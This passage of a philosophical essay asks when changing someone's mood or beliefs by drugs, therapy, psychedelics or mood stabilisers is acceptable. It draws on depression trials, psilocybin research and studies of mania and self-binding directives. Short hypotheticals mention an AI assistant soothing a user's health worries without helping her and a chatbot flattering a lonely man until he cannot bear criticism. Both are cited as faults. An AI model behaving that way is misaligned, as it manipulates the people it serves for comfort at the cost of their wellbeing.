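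But the report also said that the new drugs would greatly help people with chronic depression, because they could repair the capacity for a normal emotional life. A depressed man who feels nothing when his daughter visits has already lost the link between his mood and his life, and a drug may restore it. Alice is losing that link without taking any drug, because her AI assistant soothes her worries about her health instead of helping her eat well. The report describes a real danger, but the route rule would miss cases like Alice's and forbid drugs that could help the depressed man.

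### Levy's reply

The philosopher Neil Levy defends what he calls the parity principle, which holds that the morality of changing a mind, whether one's own or another person's, depends only on the effect on the person and not on the means used. Perring, who reviewed Levy's 2007 book on neuroethics, quotes a weaker version, which compares changes to the brain with changes to the things outside it that people use to think. It holds that the two are equally objectionable to the extent that the same objections apply to both. For example, secretly rewriting the diary of a man with a failing memory seems wrong for much the same reasons as tampering with his memory.

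Levy argues, against Bublitz and Merkel, that indirect influences, which people process psychologically, can undermine their control as badly as direct ones, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He adds that indirect influences currently threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb.

The first of these arguments is convincing. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), gives the examples of subliminal images and of loot boxes, the random prizes in some computer games, which work by conditioning players. The second is weaker. Advertising has harmed most people's autonomy more than secret drugging has, but advertisers may reach a person thousands of times a year, and probably nobody has ever drugged him in secret. The difference so far doesn't show which would be worse if both were equally easy.

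Douglas thinks people have a right against some changes to their minds made by processes that don't respond to reasons. Acting physically on someone's brain without consent is the clearest violation, but some psychological influences also violate this right. This view seems better than objecting only to influences that bypass the senses, because it rules out the loot box as well as the drugged tea.

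A drug can also make someone more responsive to reasons. Suppose a woman is too depressed to follow a paragraph or benefit from her therapist's questions. After six weeks on an antidepressant, she can concentrate well enough to fill in a thought record, and she decides that the evidence doesn't support her beliefs about herself. The strict reasons rule would have forbidden the drug, and she would have lost the chance to be persuaded. Bublitz wouldn't object to the drug, since the woman agreed to take it, and neither would Levy, since it helped her.

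### How much do therapy and drugs overlap?

People who take antidepressants benefit from more than the chemical, just as people in therapy benefit from more than the arguments. Most of the improvement seen with the drugs in the FDA trials also occurred with placebo. Apart from depression lifting by itself, that improvement presumably came from things like hope and a doctor's attention, which reach patients through their senses. So on Bublitz's definition, someone who takes an antidepressant gets an indirect intervention along with the direct one. But the hope has little to do with reasons, since a man who feels better because he thinks he is on a good drug hasn't learned anything new about his life.

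Most therapies also share ingredients such as a sympathetic listener and the expectation of getting better, which psychologists call common factors. Patients who get on well with their therapist tend to improve more, but patients who are improving probably also find their therapist easier to like, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the relationship. CBT often does no better than other active treatments. This could be because the common factors produce most of the benefit, or because each therapy has its own ingredients that happen to work about equally well.

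Trials that directly compare CBT with antidepressants have generally found similar improvements in depression by the end of treatment, and larger improvements in patients who received both. After treatment stops, patients who recovered with CBT tend to relapse less often than patients who recovered on a drug. They seem to do about as well as people who keep taking the drug.

This seems to support the reasons rule. Tom can go on questioning his gloomy thoughts after his last appointment, but the drug stops working soon after he stops taking it. But there are other possible explanations. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but researchers can only study relapse in people who got better. Those who got better with CBT may have been less likely to relapse anyway than those who got better on the drug. Withdrawal symptoms can also look like relapse.

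Even if the advantage is entirely real, it is consistent with the parity principle, because a lasting benefit is an effect on the person. It is a good reason to offer Tom CBT first, but not to withhold antidepressants from someone who has tried CBT without success or would have to wait a year for it.

### Can a pill give someone the right feeling?

Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, makes the worry about mood and life more precise by distinguishing two kinds of reason. Hedonic reasons are reasons to make ourselves feel better, such as the reason to take a painkiller. Affective reasons are reasons to feel something because of what has happened, such as the reason to grieve when a friend dies. He thinks affective reasons usually take priority when the two conflict. Most of us wouldn't think it right to take a holiday that prevented us from grieving for someone we loved,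 even if it made us feel better. But he thinks the pain still matters. We comfort the bereaved partly because they are suffering, and their suffering may become bad enough to outweigh the reason to grieve.

A man going through a bitter divorce may be about as miserable as his situation warrants, or his misery may be much deeper and last much longer. If his misery is excessive, a pill that lifts his mood brings his feelings closer to the ones he has reason to have. If it is proportionate, the pill takes them further away, and Kahane thinks it seems wrong for him to take it. Kahane argues that when we call such a man depressed and in need of treatment, we are first of all judging that his feelings don't fit his circumstances, whatever is going on in his brain.

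That judgement is hard to make precisely. Grief usually fades even though the death is as great a loss as ever, so the size of the loss can't be all that determines how much grief is right. A fitting feeling also doesn't always deserve protection. A woman whose partner has spent years convincing her that she is going mad may have every reason to feel hopeless. If an antidepressant gave her the energy to leave him, it would be cruel to withhold it because her hopelessness was justified. Kahane recognises such practical reasons for taking a pill but tends to rank them below affective ones, which seems wrong in this case.

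Kahane also asks about people who have good reason to be happy. Suppose a woman's life is going well and a pill makes her happy about it. Her feeling is right, but it apparently comes from the pill rather than from her life. In Kahane's terms, she conforms to her reasons without responding to them. He compares this to a pill that makes people believe in evolution. Someone who took it would have a true belief that wasn't based on the evidence. If their upbringing made it impossible for the evidence to persuade them, the pill might still be better than nothing.

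Antidepressants may not work like the evolution pill. Kahane points out that a mood, unlike an emotion, is a general disposition that affects how people respond to many things. A drug that improves the woman's mood might make it easier for her to notice and enjoy what is good, and then she would be responding to her life after all. This fits Harmer's theory that antidepressants first change how people process emotional information.

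Emotional blunting is evidence that drugs can also do the opposite. Arthur, who suddenly felt nothing for his girlfriend, lost a feeling he had good reason to have. Therapy may carry a similar risk. Kahane suspects that some cognitive therapy works by suppressing people's response to things that really are bad.

On balance he favours drugs that lift mood, partly because he thinks we should generally let the good things in life affect our feelings more than the bad ones. He also argues that people's feelings already fit their lives poorly, because happiness depends a good deal on inborn temperament and tends to return to its usual level after triumphs and disasters. He mentions exceptions, such as pain and constant noise, which people don't get used to.

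The argument from temperament works for people who are gloomier than their lives warrant. But if a cheerful man hasn't noticed that his wife is miserable, lifting his mood would make it fit his circumstances even less. Kahane accepts this, and says that some people might benefit from a treatment that made them feel bad when they should.

### What is left of the two rules?

The route rule is still useful as a warning against changing people's minds without asking them. Someone who doesn't know there is a drug in his tea can't resist it, and may think he is more content because of the weather. The rule is much less useful when a patient knows what the drug does and asks for it.

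The strict reasons rule fails in the case of the woman who needed a drug before she could follow an argument. A better test would be whether a treatment leaves the person more or less able to weigh reasons. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer draws a related distinction between giving people particular ideas or motives and making them better at arriving at the right ones, without deciding in advance what those are. Heath chose the desires he wanted B-19 to have, whereas a doctor who prescribes an antidepressant so that a patient can think clearly leaves the conclusions to her.

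The test handles many of the cases well. It permits CBT and the antidepressant that restores concentration, and it counts against the implant of the woman who couldn't stop adjusting the dial. It also rules out a chatbot that flatters a lonely man until he can't bear criticism from anyone else.

The test can account for blunting only if "weighing" includes feeling. The man with the bullying boss may be able to list everything his boss has done to him and still not mind enough to leave. If the test measured only his reasoning, the drug that numbed him would pass.

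It can also be too strict. Heavy sedation leaves a dying man less able to weigh anything, but if he is in agony and asks for it, a doctor should be able to give it to him. An exception for people who choose to give up some clarity would cover him, but it would also cover anyone who wanted to become a wirehead.

The implant that never switches off is a harder case. Its owner might follow every argument against it and agree that her old life had more in it, yet have no desire to go back. Whether she can still weigh reasons depends on whether understanding them is enough or they must also be able to move her. Symptom scales wouldn't settle this. The PHQ-9 has a question about concentration, but none about whether a good reason could still change the patient's mind. An AI could ask her directly, but she might not know, especially if the change was as hard to notice as Focquaert and Schermer fear.

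## Do psychedelic treatments work by giving comforting beliefs?

A therapist who questions Tom's belief that he is worthless does it openly, one thought at a time. Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, can apparently change what someone thinks about death or consciousness in an afternoon, without anyone arguing for the new view. Many patients feel better afterwards. If they feel better because they now believe something comforting but false about the universe, the treatment breaks the truth rule, even though nobody has lied to them.

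### A day on psilocybin

*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) describes a London trial with 89 healthy volunteers. The volunteers attended a group preparation session the day before dosing. The next day, each swallowed five capsules of either psilocybin or starch and spent five or six hours with a chaperone. A psychiatrist and a lead therapist supervised the chaperones. The team then talked to the volunteers about what had happened before sending them home. Depressed patients usually have more sessions with a therapist before and after, and typically lie down with eyeshades on and music playing.

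The philosopher Chris Letheby writes in *Naturalistic Entheogenics* (2021) that the effects of psychedelics range from slightly brighter colours to complete immersion in alien worlds or ancient civilisations. Time often seems to slow down. Some people think about themselves less than usual, and others lose all sense of being a separate self.

At a fairly high dose and in favourable surroundings, as many as half to two-thirds of volunteers have what researchers call a mystical-type experience. The standard questionnaires measure feelings of unity, sacredness, great happiness and being outside time and space, and the impression of meeting ultimate reality directly. In *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, 13 of 39 volunteers ranked their session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives.

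### What the depression trials have found

A Swedish trial gave 35 people with recurrent depression either 25 mg of psilocybin or niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush. UA.News' *In Sweden, psilocybin reduced depression symptoms within two days* reports that after eight days, scores on the Montgomery-Åsberg depression scale had fallen by 9.7 points with psilocybin and 2.4 with niacin. After six weeks, 53 per cent of the psilocybin group were in remission (more or less free of symptoms), against 6 per cent of the niacin group. A year later the psilocybin figure was unchanged, but enough of the niacin group had recovered that the difference was no longer statistically significant. Two people who took psilocybin had severe, persistent anxiety that needed medical attention.

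Helus Pharma makes a modified form of psilocin, the substance into which the body converts psilocybin. In its late-stage trial, 222 people took either this drug or a placebo while staying on their usual antidepressant. At six weeks, depression scores had fallen by 19.5 points with the drug and 11.9 points with the placebo, according to BioSpace's *Serious adverse events mar robust efficacy data for Helus' psychedelic*. The gap was still 7 points at twelve weeks. Helus also disclosed three serious adverse events that it linked to the treatment: two cases of depression and a suicide attempt by a patient whom the drug had not helped.

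Compass Pathways has the largest programme, which is testing psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression, meaning depression that at least two adequate courses of antidepressants have not helped enough. Nearly 600 people took part in its second late-stage trial, according to Pinching's *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360* (2026). BioSpace's *Compass to submit psilocybin depression drug for approval imminently after stock wobbles* reports that 39 per cent of those who received two full doses had a clinically meaningful improvement by week six. The benefit lasted until week 26. Some people in the comparison group will have improved as well, so that percentage doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the drug.

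LSD may follow, as Cara (2026), in *LSD Just Passed Its Biggest Test Yet for Treating Depression*, reports that a single dose beat placebo in a late-stage trial by Definium Therapeutics. The companies announced these results themselves, and outside researchers will need the full data to judge them.

No classic psychedelic had FDA approval in late November 2026. Compass completed its application for psilocybin on 9 November, and Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reported a week earlier that the non-profit Usona Institute had filed one for major depression more broadly. Both had vouchers for a review within one or two months, but the FDA has reportedly shelved the voucher scheme. A first approval in 2027 is still possible, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.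 The Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would then have to reclassify the drug before anyone could sell it.

Europe has no general licence for psilocybin, but some countries allow limited use. Switzerland lets doctors apply to treat individual patients with psychedelics, and Germany opened a small compassionate-use programme for psilocybin in 2025.

### Patients can usually tell what they took

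Nearly all the patients in the Swedish trial correctly identified which treatment they had received. Patients who spend an afternoon feeling merged with the universe can tell that they didn't take niacin, a vitamin. Niacin causes flushing, which might mislead a few people for half an hour.

As in the ketamine trials, patients who know they have had the real drug may improve partly out of hope. Those who know they haven't may be bitterly disappointed, especially if they joined the trial because nothing else had worked, and that makes the drug look even better. Suppose psilocybin itself improves scores by 4 points, hope adds 2, and disappointment worsens the other group's scores by 1. The trial would then show an advantage of 7 points. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the figures from Sweden and from Helus could be roughly right or about twice as large as they should be.

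The problem has already affected one application for drug approval. MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, tends to make people feel warm and trusting, and is not a classic psychedelic. In August 2024 the FDA turned down MDMA with therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another late-stage trial. Its advisers had complained, among other things, that most participants could tell whether they had received MDMA.

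Researchers can compare psilocybin with a tiny dose of the same drug or with another drug that people can feel. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues recommend a comparison dose below 10 mg, since volunteers still noticed strong effects at 10. But a patient who feels very little will probably guess that they got the comparison dose. Anaesthetising patients, as one team did with ketamine, would keep them from knowing which treatment they got. But if psilocybin works through the experience, anaesthesia would also stop it from working.

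### The objection and Letheby's answer

Some patients with terminal cancer come out of a psilocybin session less afraid and feeling strongly that consciousness continues after death. The journalist Michael Pollan asked in 2015 whether the therapy was "simply foisting a comforting delusion on the sick and dying". Letheby calls this the Comforting Delusion Objection and makes it the main subject of his book *Philosophy of Psychedelics*.

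He states it as an argument. Naturalism is true, which for him means that the mind is physical and that there are no gods or souls. If so, psychedelic therapy is bad for patients' grasp of reality. Doctors should hesitate to prescribe a treatment that is bad in this way, so they should hesitate to prescribe psychedelics.

Letheby describes several responses to this objection. The religious scholar Huston Smith thought that psychedelics reveal a reality greater than the ordinary one, so he would have rejected naturalism. Others accept naturalism but think that relieving misery matters more than accurate metaphysics, and some accept the objection's conclusion. Letheby grants both naturalism and the importance of truth, but thinks the therapy does little harm to patients' grasp of reality.

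Letheby first asks whether the experience matters at all. Psychedelics make nerve cells in a dish grow new connections, and this growth might relieve depression while the visions are a side effect. Letheby doubts that growth is the main mechanism, because the best predictor of lasting benefit is a mystical-type experience, not the dose. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because dose can't predict who improves in a trial where everyone on the drug takes 25 mg, and people who have a stronger experience on the same dose may just have absorbed more of it.

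Next he asks whether the comforting beliefs cause the improvement. Some patients improve without acquiring any. Also, any experience of unity and awe that is intense enough counts as mystical on the questionnaires, whatever the person concludes from it. Pollan had an experience on psilocybin that met the criteria, and he remained a naturalist.

Letheby thinks the benefit comes mainly from a change in how people see themselves. In one online survey, psychological insight predicted falls in depression and anxiety better than mystical experience did. More than 95 per cent of respondents reported insights such as finding ways to see their problems more clearly. During a few hours when his usual sense of himself is weak, Tom might notice what CBT tries to teach more slowly, that "I am worthless" is a thought he keeps having and not a fact.

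This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A questionnaire about insight measures whether people felt they had learned something, and they can be wrong about themselves as well as about the universe. A man who leaves a session certain that his father never loved him would score highly. The truth rule applies to him at least as much as to someone who now believes in a cosmic mind, and his belief is more likely to cause trouble with his family.

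The reply is also more convincing for depression than for the fear of dying. Tom's problem is what he thinks of himself, so it makes sense that seeing himself differently would help. A dying woman may mostly fear ceasing to exist, and believing that she won't would directly relieve that fear. Some patients recover without such beliefs, but that doesn't show that she could.

### Do people's beliefs actually change?

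*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, including Letheby, 2021) reports a survey of people before a psychedelic ceremony and again four weeks and six months later. On average, they moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards ideas such as panpsychism, which holds that everything has some kind of mind. The effect size was 0.33 at four weeks and 0.46 at six months, and 0.73 at six months among people taking a psychedelic for the first time. The comparison over time covered only 122 of the 866 respondents, and people impressed by the ceremony may have been more willing to keep answering.

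Participants whose metaphysical beliefs shifted more also gained more in wellbeing, as we would expect if the new beliefs comforted them. But an overwhelming experience could have changed both their beliefs and their mood without either affecting the other. The shift in beliefs also depended partly on how emotionally in step with the group participants felt and how readily they conformed to their peers, so they may have picked up some of their new beliefs from others in the group.

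Timmermann and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 59 depressed patients received either psilocybin or six weeks of the SSRI escitalopram. Beliefs shifted in the psilocybin group (effect size 0.45) but not significantly in the escitalopram group. Unlike a survey without a comparison group, a randomised trial can show that the treatment as a whole caused the shift. But the difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction, and not on the more usual two-tailed test. Patients could also probably tell which drug they had taken, and many people expect psychedelics to make them more spiritual.

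A survey by Sandeep Nayak and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found a much bigger change. In it, 36 per cent of participants said they had been atheists or other non-believers before their psychedelic experience, and 13 per cent said they were non-believers afterwards. But the researchers had advertised it as a survey about belief change, which probably attracted people with a conversion to describe, and it relied on participants' memories of their earlier beliefs.

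Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, fixed both problems. They recruited people who were already planning to take psilocybin, didn't mention beliefs in the advertisement, and asked the questions before and after. Among 657 people, the share of non-believers went from 24 to 25 per cent and the share of believers from 46 to 47 per cent. Views on whether the mind is physical didn't change significantly. People became somewhat more willing to think that insects, fungi and plants are conscious, with an effect size of 0.35 for insects.

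This is the better of the two surveys, but it could have missed real changes in belief. Almost 8,000 people answered the first questionnaire, but more than nine in ten dropped out. Most of those who remained had taken psychedelics before, so any change in their beliefs may have happened years earlier. An exploratory analysis of the first-timers did find some movement away from materialism. Very few participants took psilocybin in a ceremony, which could explain why Timmermann's ceremony-goers changed more. Perhaps the drug makes people less sure of their beliefs, and the setting influences which new ones they adopt.

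*Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use* describes how Nayak's group also reported lasting falls in depression and anxiety among 2,833 psilocybin users. These people probably came from the same survey project. If so, users on the whole felt better though their view of the universe didn't change, which supports Letheby. But there was no control group, so some of them might have improved without psilocybin.

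The London trial did have a control group, though its volunteers were healthy. They rated how much their values had changed, on a scale from minus 2 to plus 2. Twelve weeks after dosing, the volunteers given 25 mg of psilocybin had ratings 0.52 points higher than the placebo group for self-acceptance and 0.37 points higher for spirituality, with no difference for religiousness. This pattern also fits Letheby's view, but the volunteers almost certainly knew which capsules they had taken and may have reported changes they had heard psilocybin causes.

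Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which patients with stronger mystical experiences tended to improve more. The experience comes before the measured improvement, which is consistent with its causing the improvement, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to have a mystical experience. Hopeful, trusting patients may both have better sessions and be more likely to recover. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and wellbeing* connects past psychedelic use to wellbeing through the belief that reality is fundamentally mental. This is hard to interpret, because happy people may find that belief easier to accept.

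Beliefs about the universe are probably not the main reason depressed people improve on psilocybin. They may matter a great deal for a minority, but averages across patients don't show this.

### Should the truth rule forbid an unproven comfort?

Nobody can show the dying woman whether her consciousness will end. The truth rule forbids false beliefs, so an AI that applied it to her would first have to decide whether naturalism is true. If the AI decided that naturalism is true, it would have to advise her against psilocybin, and presumably against seeing the hospital chaplain. If it permitted only proven beliefs, it would also have to discourage most religion and much ordinary hope.

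Limiting the rule to beliefs that the evidence clearly contradicts would avoid this. If the woman came out of her session convinced that psilocybin had cured her tumour, a scan could show that she was mistaken. It would be wrong to leave her believing it, however happy it made her, because she might stop her treatment. Her belief in an afterlife doesn't contradict any scan, so the limited rule wouldn't apply to it.

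But the limited rule misses a possible fault in the woman's reasoning. Cheung and Yaden (2024), in *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, cite William James's view that mystical experiences can't provide evidence for a non-naturalistic universe. If he was right, she has become more confident without learning anything, which would be a fault even if there is an afterlife. Kahane's evolution pill would cause the same fault. Confidence can also fall. Of the people in Timmermann's survey who firmly believed at the start that mind and body are separate, 37 per cent ended up with no preference or a mixed view, which may well be an improvement on certainty.

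It therefore seems reasonable to allow a treatment that may leave people with unproven beliefs, as long as nobody uses it to plant them. Psychedelics make people more suggestible, so a therapist who remarks during a session that the universe is made of love may be planting that belief. Cheung and Yaden think that clinicians should not push any worldview. They also oppose a proposal to offer patients an optional menu of metaphysical positions afterwards, because it might exaggerate changes in belief that are often small. They would let patients raise the subject and draw their own conclusions. An AI that kept patients company during sessions would need to show at least as much restraint, since it might be talking to thousands of people in that suggestible state.

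### What consent would have to disclose

Timmermann's team and Nayak's both say that patients should be told, before they agree to treatment, that their worldview might change. To be honest, clinicians would have to say that most people's basic beliefs seem to change little, that first-time users' beliefs may change more, and that a few people's change enormously. *Navigating groundlessness*, an interview study of people who had struggled after psychedelic experiences, includes an atheist who became a Buddhist nun and someone who had been considering becoming a rabbi but became a pagan. Eight of the 26 participants had moved from a materialist and atheist view to a spiritual one. Such large changes are probably rarer among people whose sessions went well.

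Patients would also need to know that an idea about their parents, just like an idea about God, can feel like a revelation whether or not it is true. It would be sensible to suggest that they wait some weeks before leaving a marriage or a religion because of something they saw. They should also hear about the lasting anxiety in the Swedish trial, and that the advertised benefits may be overstated because patients in trials could tell what they had taken.

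Telling a suggestible patient that psilocybin may make her more spiritual could help make it happen. A doctor can reduce this risk by telling her well before the session and mentioning that many people's beliefs don't change at all. Saying nothing would be worse, because a patient who values her atheism or her church might reasonably prefer to try another treatment first.

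## When does psychiatry treat a good mood as a problem?

Some people leave a psilocybin session sure that they have seen something profound. People can have the same feeling during mania, without taking anything, and psychiatrists prescribe drugs to stop it from coming back, even though patients often enjoy it. The psychiatrists' reasons might also be reasons for an AI not to produce such feelings.

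### What counts as mania

American psychiatrists diagnose mania using the DSM-5, their profession's manual. The patient must have had an unusually high or irritable mood, with raised energy or activity, for at least a week. They must also have at least three of these seven symptoms, or four if their mood is only irritable: inflated self-esteem, little need for sleep, talking more than usual, racing thoughts, distractibility, increased activity or restlessness, and reckless behaviour such as spending sprees. The episode must also seriously disrupt their work or social life, require hospital care, or include psychosis, such as delusions or hallucinations.

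Hypomania has the same list of symptoms as mania, but they only have to last four days. Other people must be able to notice the change, but it must not seriously disrupt the person's life. Someone who has had a manic episode usually gets a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder, and someone who has had both hypomania and major depression gets a diagnosis of bipolar II.

A man who is overjoyed for two weeks because his daughter has had a baby has neither condition, even if he keeps showing his colleagues photographs. He still sleeps, and he is happy about something. The psychologist June Gruber (2011) suggested that positive emotion becomes a problem in bipolar disorder when it persists whatever the situation, so that someone may feel euphoric at a funeral. This resembles Kahane's idea that a feeling may or may not fit a person's circumstances.

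The boundary between hypomania and mania is vague. According to *Hypomania what's in a name*, it depends on ill-defined words such as "marked" and "severe". It also depends partly on luck, since a woman who is elated for two weeks might lose her job under one boss but keep it under another.

### What people miss about it

For *Clouds and silver linings* (1980), the psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison and her colleagues asked 61 patients whether their illness had brought them benefits in sensitivity, sexuality, productivity, creativity and outgoingness. The 35 patients with bipolar disorder strongly agreed that it had, but few of the 26 who had only ever been depressed saw their illness this way.

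Later interview studies have found much the same. *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies with 610 participants, who valued mania for the enjoyment, energy, better relationships, achievement and creativity. But the reviewers excluded people who reported nothing good about mania, so the review can't show how common these views are. They cite an estimate that 25 to 30 per cent of people with bipolar disorder have mixed feelings about mania.

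The philosopher Paul Lodge (2024), who has bipolar I, describes his mixed feelings about mania in *"Pyrrhonism" as a therapeutic response to the allure of mania*. During his manic episode in 1994 he felt he was learning more than he had ever dreamed possible, and he "could not get enough". Afterwards he was still convinced that he had gained a great insight, but had no real sense of what it was. He stayed on medication, partly because he feared the social alienation that mania had brought, and for years he felt not quite true to himself. He no longer wants to return to mania. He now thinks the episode showed him that reality is more than anyone can fully understand, and says the tranquillity he feels is better than the joy was.

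Several people in these studies distinguished being high from being happy. Luksaite and colleagues describe interviews by Russell and Moss in which four people associated happiness with peace and connection to others, and being high with excitement and chaos. Participants in *On being and having*, a study of how people with bipolar disorder see themselves, similarly separated lasting benefits, such as empathy, from tempting ones that did not last. In *Comparing Happiness and Hypomania Risk*, happiness barely correlated with scores on a questionnaire about hypomanic tendencies (0.02 to 0.11).

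Folstad and Mansell asked 103 people with bipolar disorder whether they would permanently remove it if they could, and 73 per cent said they would. We can't tell from this how many would give up mania alone, because removing the disorder would also remove their depression.

### Why people stop taking lithium

Lithium is a standard drug for preventing further episodes of bipolar disorder, and it reduces the risk of suicide. Öhlund, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons for lithium discontinuation in men and women with bipolar disorder*, reviewed the records of 873 patients in northern Sweden who had taken lithium and found that 54 per cent had stopped at least once, intending to stop for good.

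According to the records, these patients mostly stopped treatment for reasons other than missing their highs. Side effects played a part in 62 per cent of the 561 episodes with a known reason, most commonly diarrhoea and tremor. Patients stopped because they felt well in 4.6 per cent of episodes, and emotional blunting was a reason in 5.5 per cent. The patient initiated the stop in 29 of the 31 episodes that involved blunting, and the doctor in two. Blunting doesn't show up in a blood test, so doctors may not know about it unless the patient complains.

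Truedson, Vallianatou and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons for discontinuing and restarting lithium multiple times*, studied patients in London who repeatedly stopped and restarted the drug. Of 2,888 eligible patients, 123 had stopped at least three times. The researchers attributed about three quarters of the first three rounds of stopping to psychiatric reasons, including feeling well, disagreeing with the diagnosis and lacking insight into the illness. But in about half of all cases the notes gave no specific explanation, and the researchers inferred a psychiatric reason, for instance because the patient had stopped taking the tablets. A patient who had carefully decided he preferred his highs could look the same in those notes as one who had lost his judgement.

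Neither study had a category for missing the highs, so both may have undercounted it. The London patients' decisions often turned out badly, whatever their reasons. More than four in five of the first restarts followed a relapse, usually a manic one, and nearly three quarters of these patients were in hospital at the time.

### What it costs

Luksaite and colleagues write that manic spending ranges from a few pairs of shoes to houses, with a risk of bankruptcy. People in a manic state may also gamble, have affairs or have unwanted pregnancies, and people with bipolar disorder divorce more often than others. Much of this harm falls on spouses and children, who don't feel the pleasure of the mania.

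The good mood itself often becomes unpleasant. Jamison, who has bipolar disorder, wrote in her memoir that the ideas become "far too fast", confusion replaces clarity, and friends' amusement turns to fear (quoted in webinar slides from the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation, 2026).

*Designing and testing of a health-economic Markov model* relies on quality-of-life ratings from 96 patients with bipolar I, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). On average, the patients rated being well between episodes at 0.80, mania at 0.54 and depression at 0.29. They rated mania much worse than being well, even though many patients remember it fondly.

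One review estimates that a third to a half of people with bipolar disorder attempt suicide at least once, and that 15 to 20 per cent die by suicide. The figure for deaths is probably too high for patients in general, because older estimates relied heavily on people who had been in hospital. People are most at risk when they are depressed or in mixed states that combine depression with manic energy. The risk is a strong reason to treat bipolar disorder, but not to object to elation that never leads to depression.

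Such elation does seem to exist. Scientific American's *Mania May Be a Mental Illness in Its Own Right* reports that hundreds of thousands of people have mania without ever becoming depressed. One is the psychologist David Ho, whose first episode began in 1997, at age 58, while he was listening to Bach. He told BPS Research Digest that mania made him "more empathic, generous and loving" and that he kept enough insight to avoid delusions of grandeur, though his friends and family might describe those weeks differently.

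### What would be best for Mr M.?

*Mild mania and well-being* (Moore, Hope and Fulford, 1994) discusses a patient called Mr M., who sometimes accepted medication and sometimes refused it. His desires and aims in life were radically different on medication and off it. The paper applies the three main philosophical theories of wellbeing to his case and finds that none gives a satisfactory recommendation.

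Mild mania increases pleasure, so a hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would apparently leave Mr M. untreated. The hedonist could reply that any later debts and depression count too, and for many patients they would outweigh the pleasure. But this reply works only if the mania has bad consequences, and the puzzle is about mania that stays mild.

According to the desire fulfilment theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. If doctors gave Mr M. whatever he wanted at the time, he would cycle endlessly between treatment and no treatment. The theory could count only his considered desires, but he may have two sets of those, and someone would have to choose between them.

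Under an objective goods theory, a doctor could decide that a steady job and a calm marriage were worth more to Mr M. than elation, regardless of what he wanted. Moore, Hope and Fulford worried that this would be paternalistic. They also considered approaches based on autonomy, rationality, personal identity and illness, but thought these didn't settle the matter either.

One reply to the paper separates three questions: whether mild mania is an illness, whether it makes Mr M. much less healthy, and whether his doctors should recommend lithium. The reply answers yes to the first and argues that the second depends on details of his life and state of mind. Even if both answers were yes, the third would remain open, because ethical considerations also matter. This is sensible, but it means that a doctor or an AI can't work out what to do for Mr M. just from calling him ill.

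### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

One way to decide between Mr M.'s two sets of desires is to ask him while he is well. In a self-binding directive, a person instructs doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Portenoy's patient asked for something similar when she begged for limits on her access to her stimulator.

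Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that an advance directive can seem the most rational choice for people who know that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage. They admit that forced treatment may be traumatic. Some countries' laws now provide for these directives, but many lawyers and doctors worry that staff might enforce one too early, while the patient can still make decisions.

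In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey by the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who took part, 77 per cent thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it. Of the 565 written explanations studied, 463 supported directives, and 89 per cent of these supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as lower risk. One person said that giving staff permission to detain them "gives back the power to me".

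Some of the 65 people who rejected the idea thought the decisions they made while ill were still valid. One did not want hospital treatment for mania, explaining, "I enjoy it, am happy, productive, and move my life on in important ways". This person's most destructive behaviour came during severe depression, so a directive that covered only depression might have suited them.

The survey has serious limits. The charity emailed 20,134 people, and only 5.6 per cent, including carers, completed a questionnaire. Those who did were probably more interested than most in planning ahead. Nobody checked their diagnoses. Among the 565 who explained their answers, 71 per cent were women and 87 per cent were white British.

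The question was also ambiguous, and its opening, "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", may have encouraged people to agree. It described a statement that staff should respect a person's care plan even if the person later disagreed with it, and a care plan can refuse treatment as well as request it. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that 20 per cent of respondents would like to refuse all medication in advance. Many of the written answers are clearly about being treated, but the 77 per cent can't all be counted as supporting forced treatment, let alone forced treatment of mania.

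Even so, many people who have experienced mania want protection from decisions they would make during it. The consent rule can give them this protection, since it requires agreement beforehand and a directive provides it. But the rule doesn't settle which decision counts when someone agrees in March and refuses in June. Following the directive requires a further judgement that the June refusal is a product of the illness. In *Mania, Urgency, and the Structure of Agency*, Elliot Porter (2024) argues that mania makes everything feel urgent, which can make people less reliable but doesn't destroy their basic capacity for autonomy. He thinks the greater danger is that others will stop recognising their choices as choices. An AI holding someone's directive could easily make that mistake by treating any cheerful refusal as a symptom.

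### What about harmless hypomania?

Medicine has three main grounds for restraining a good mood: the mood does harm, it impairs judgement, or the person objects to it when they are steadier. It is unclear whether any of these grounds applies to someone whose highs are mild and cause no trouble.

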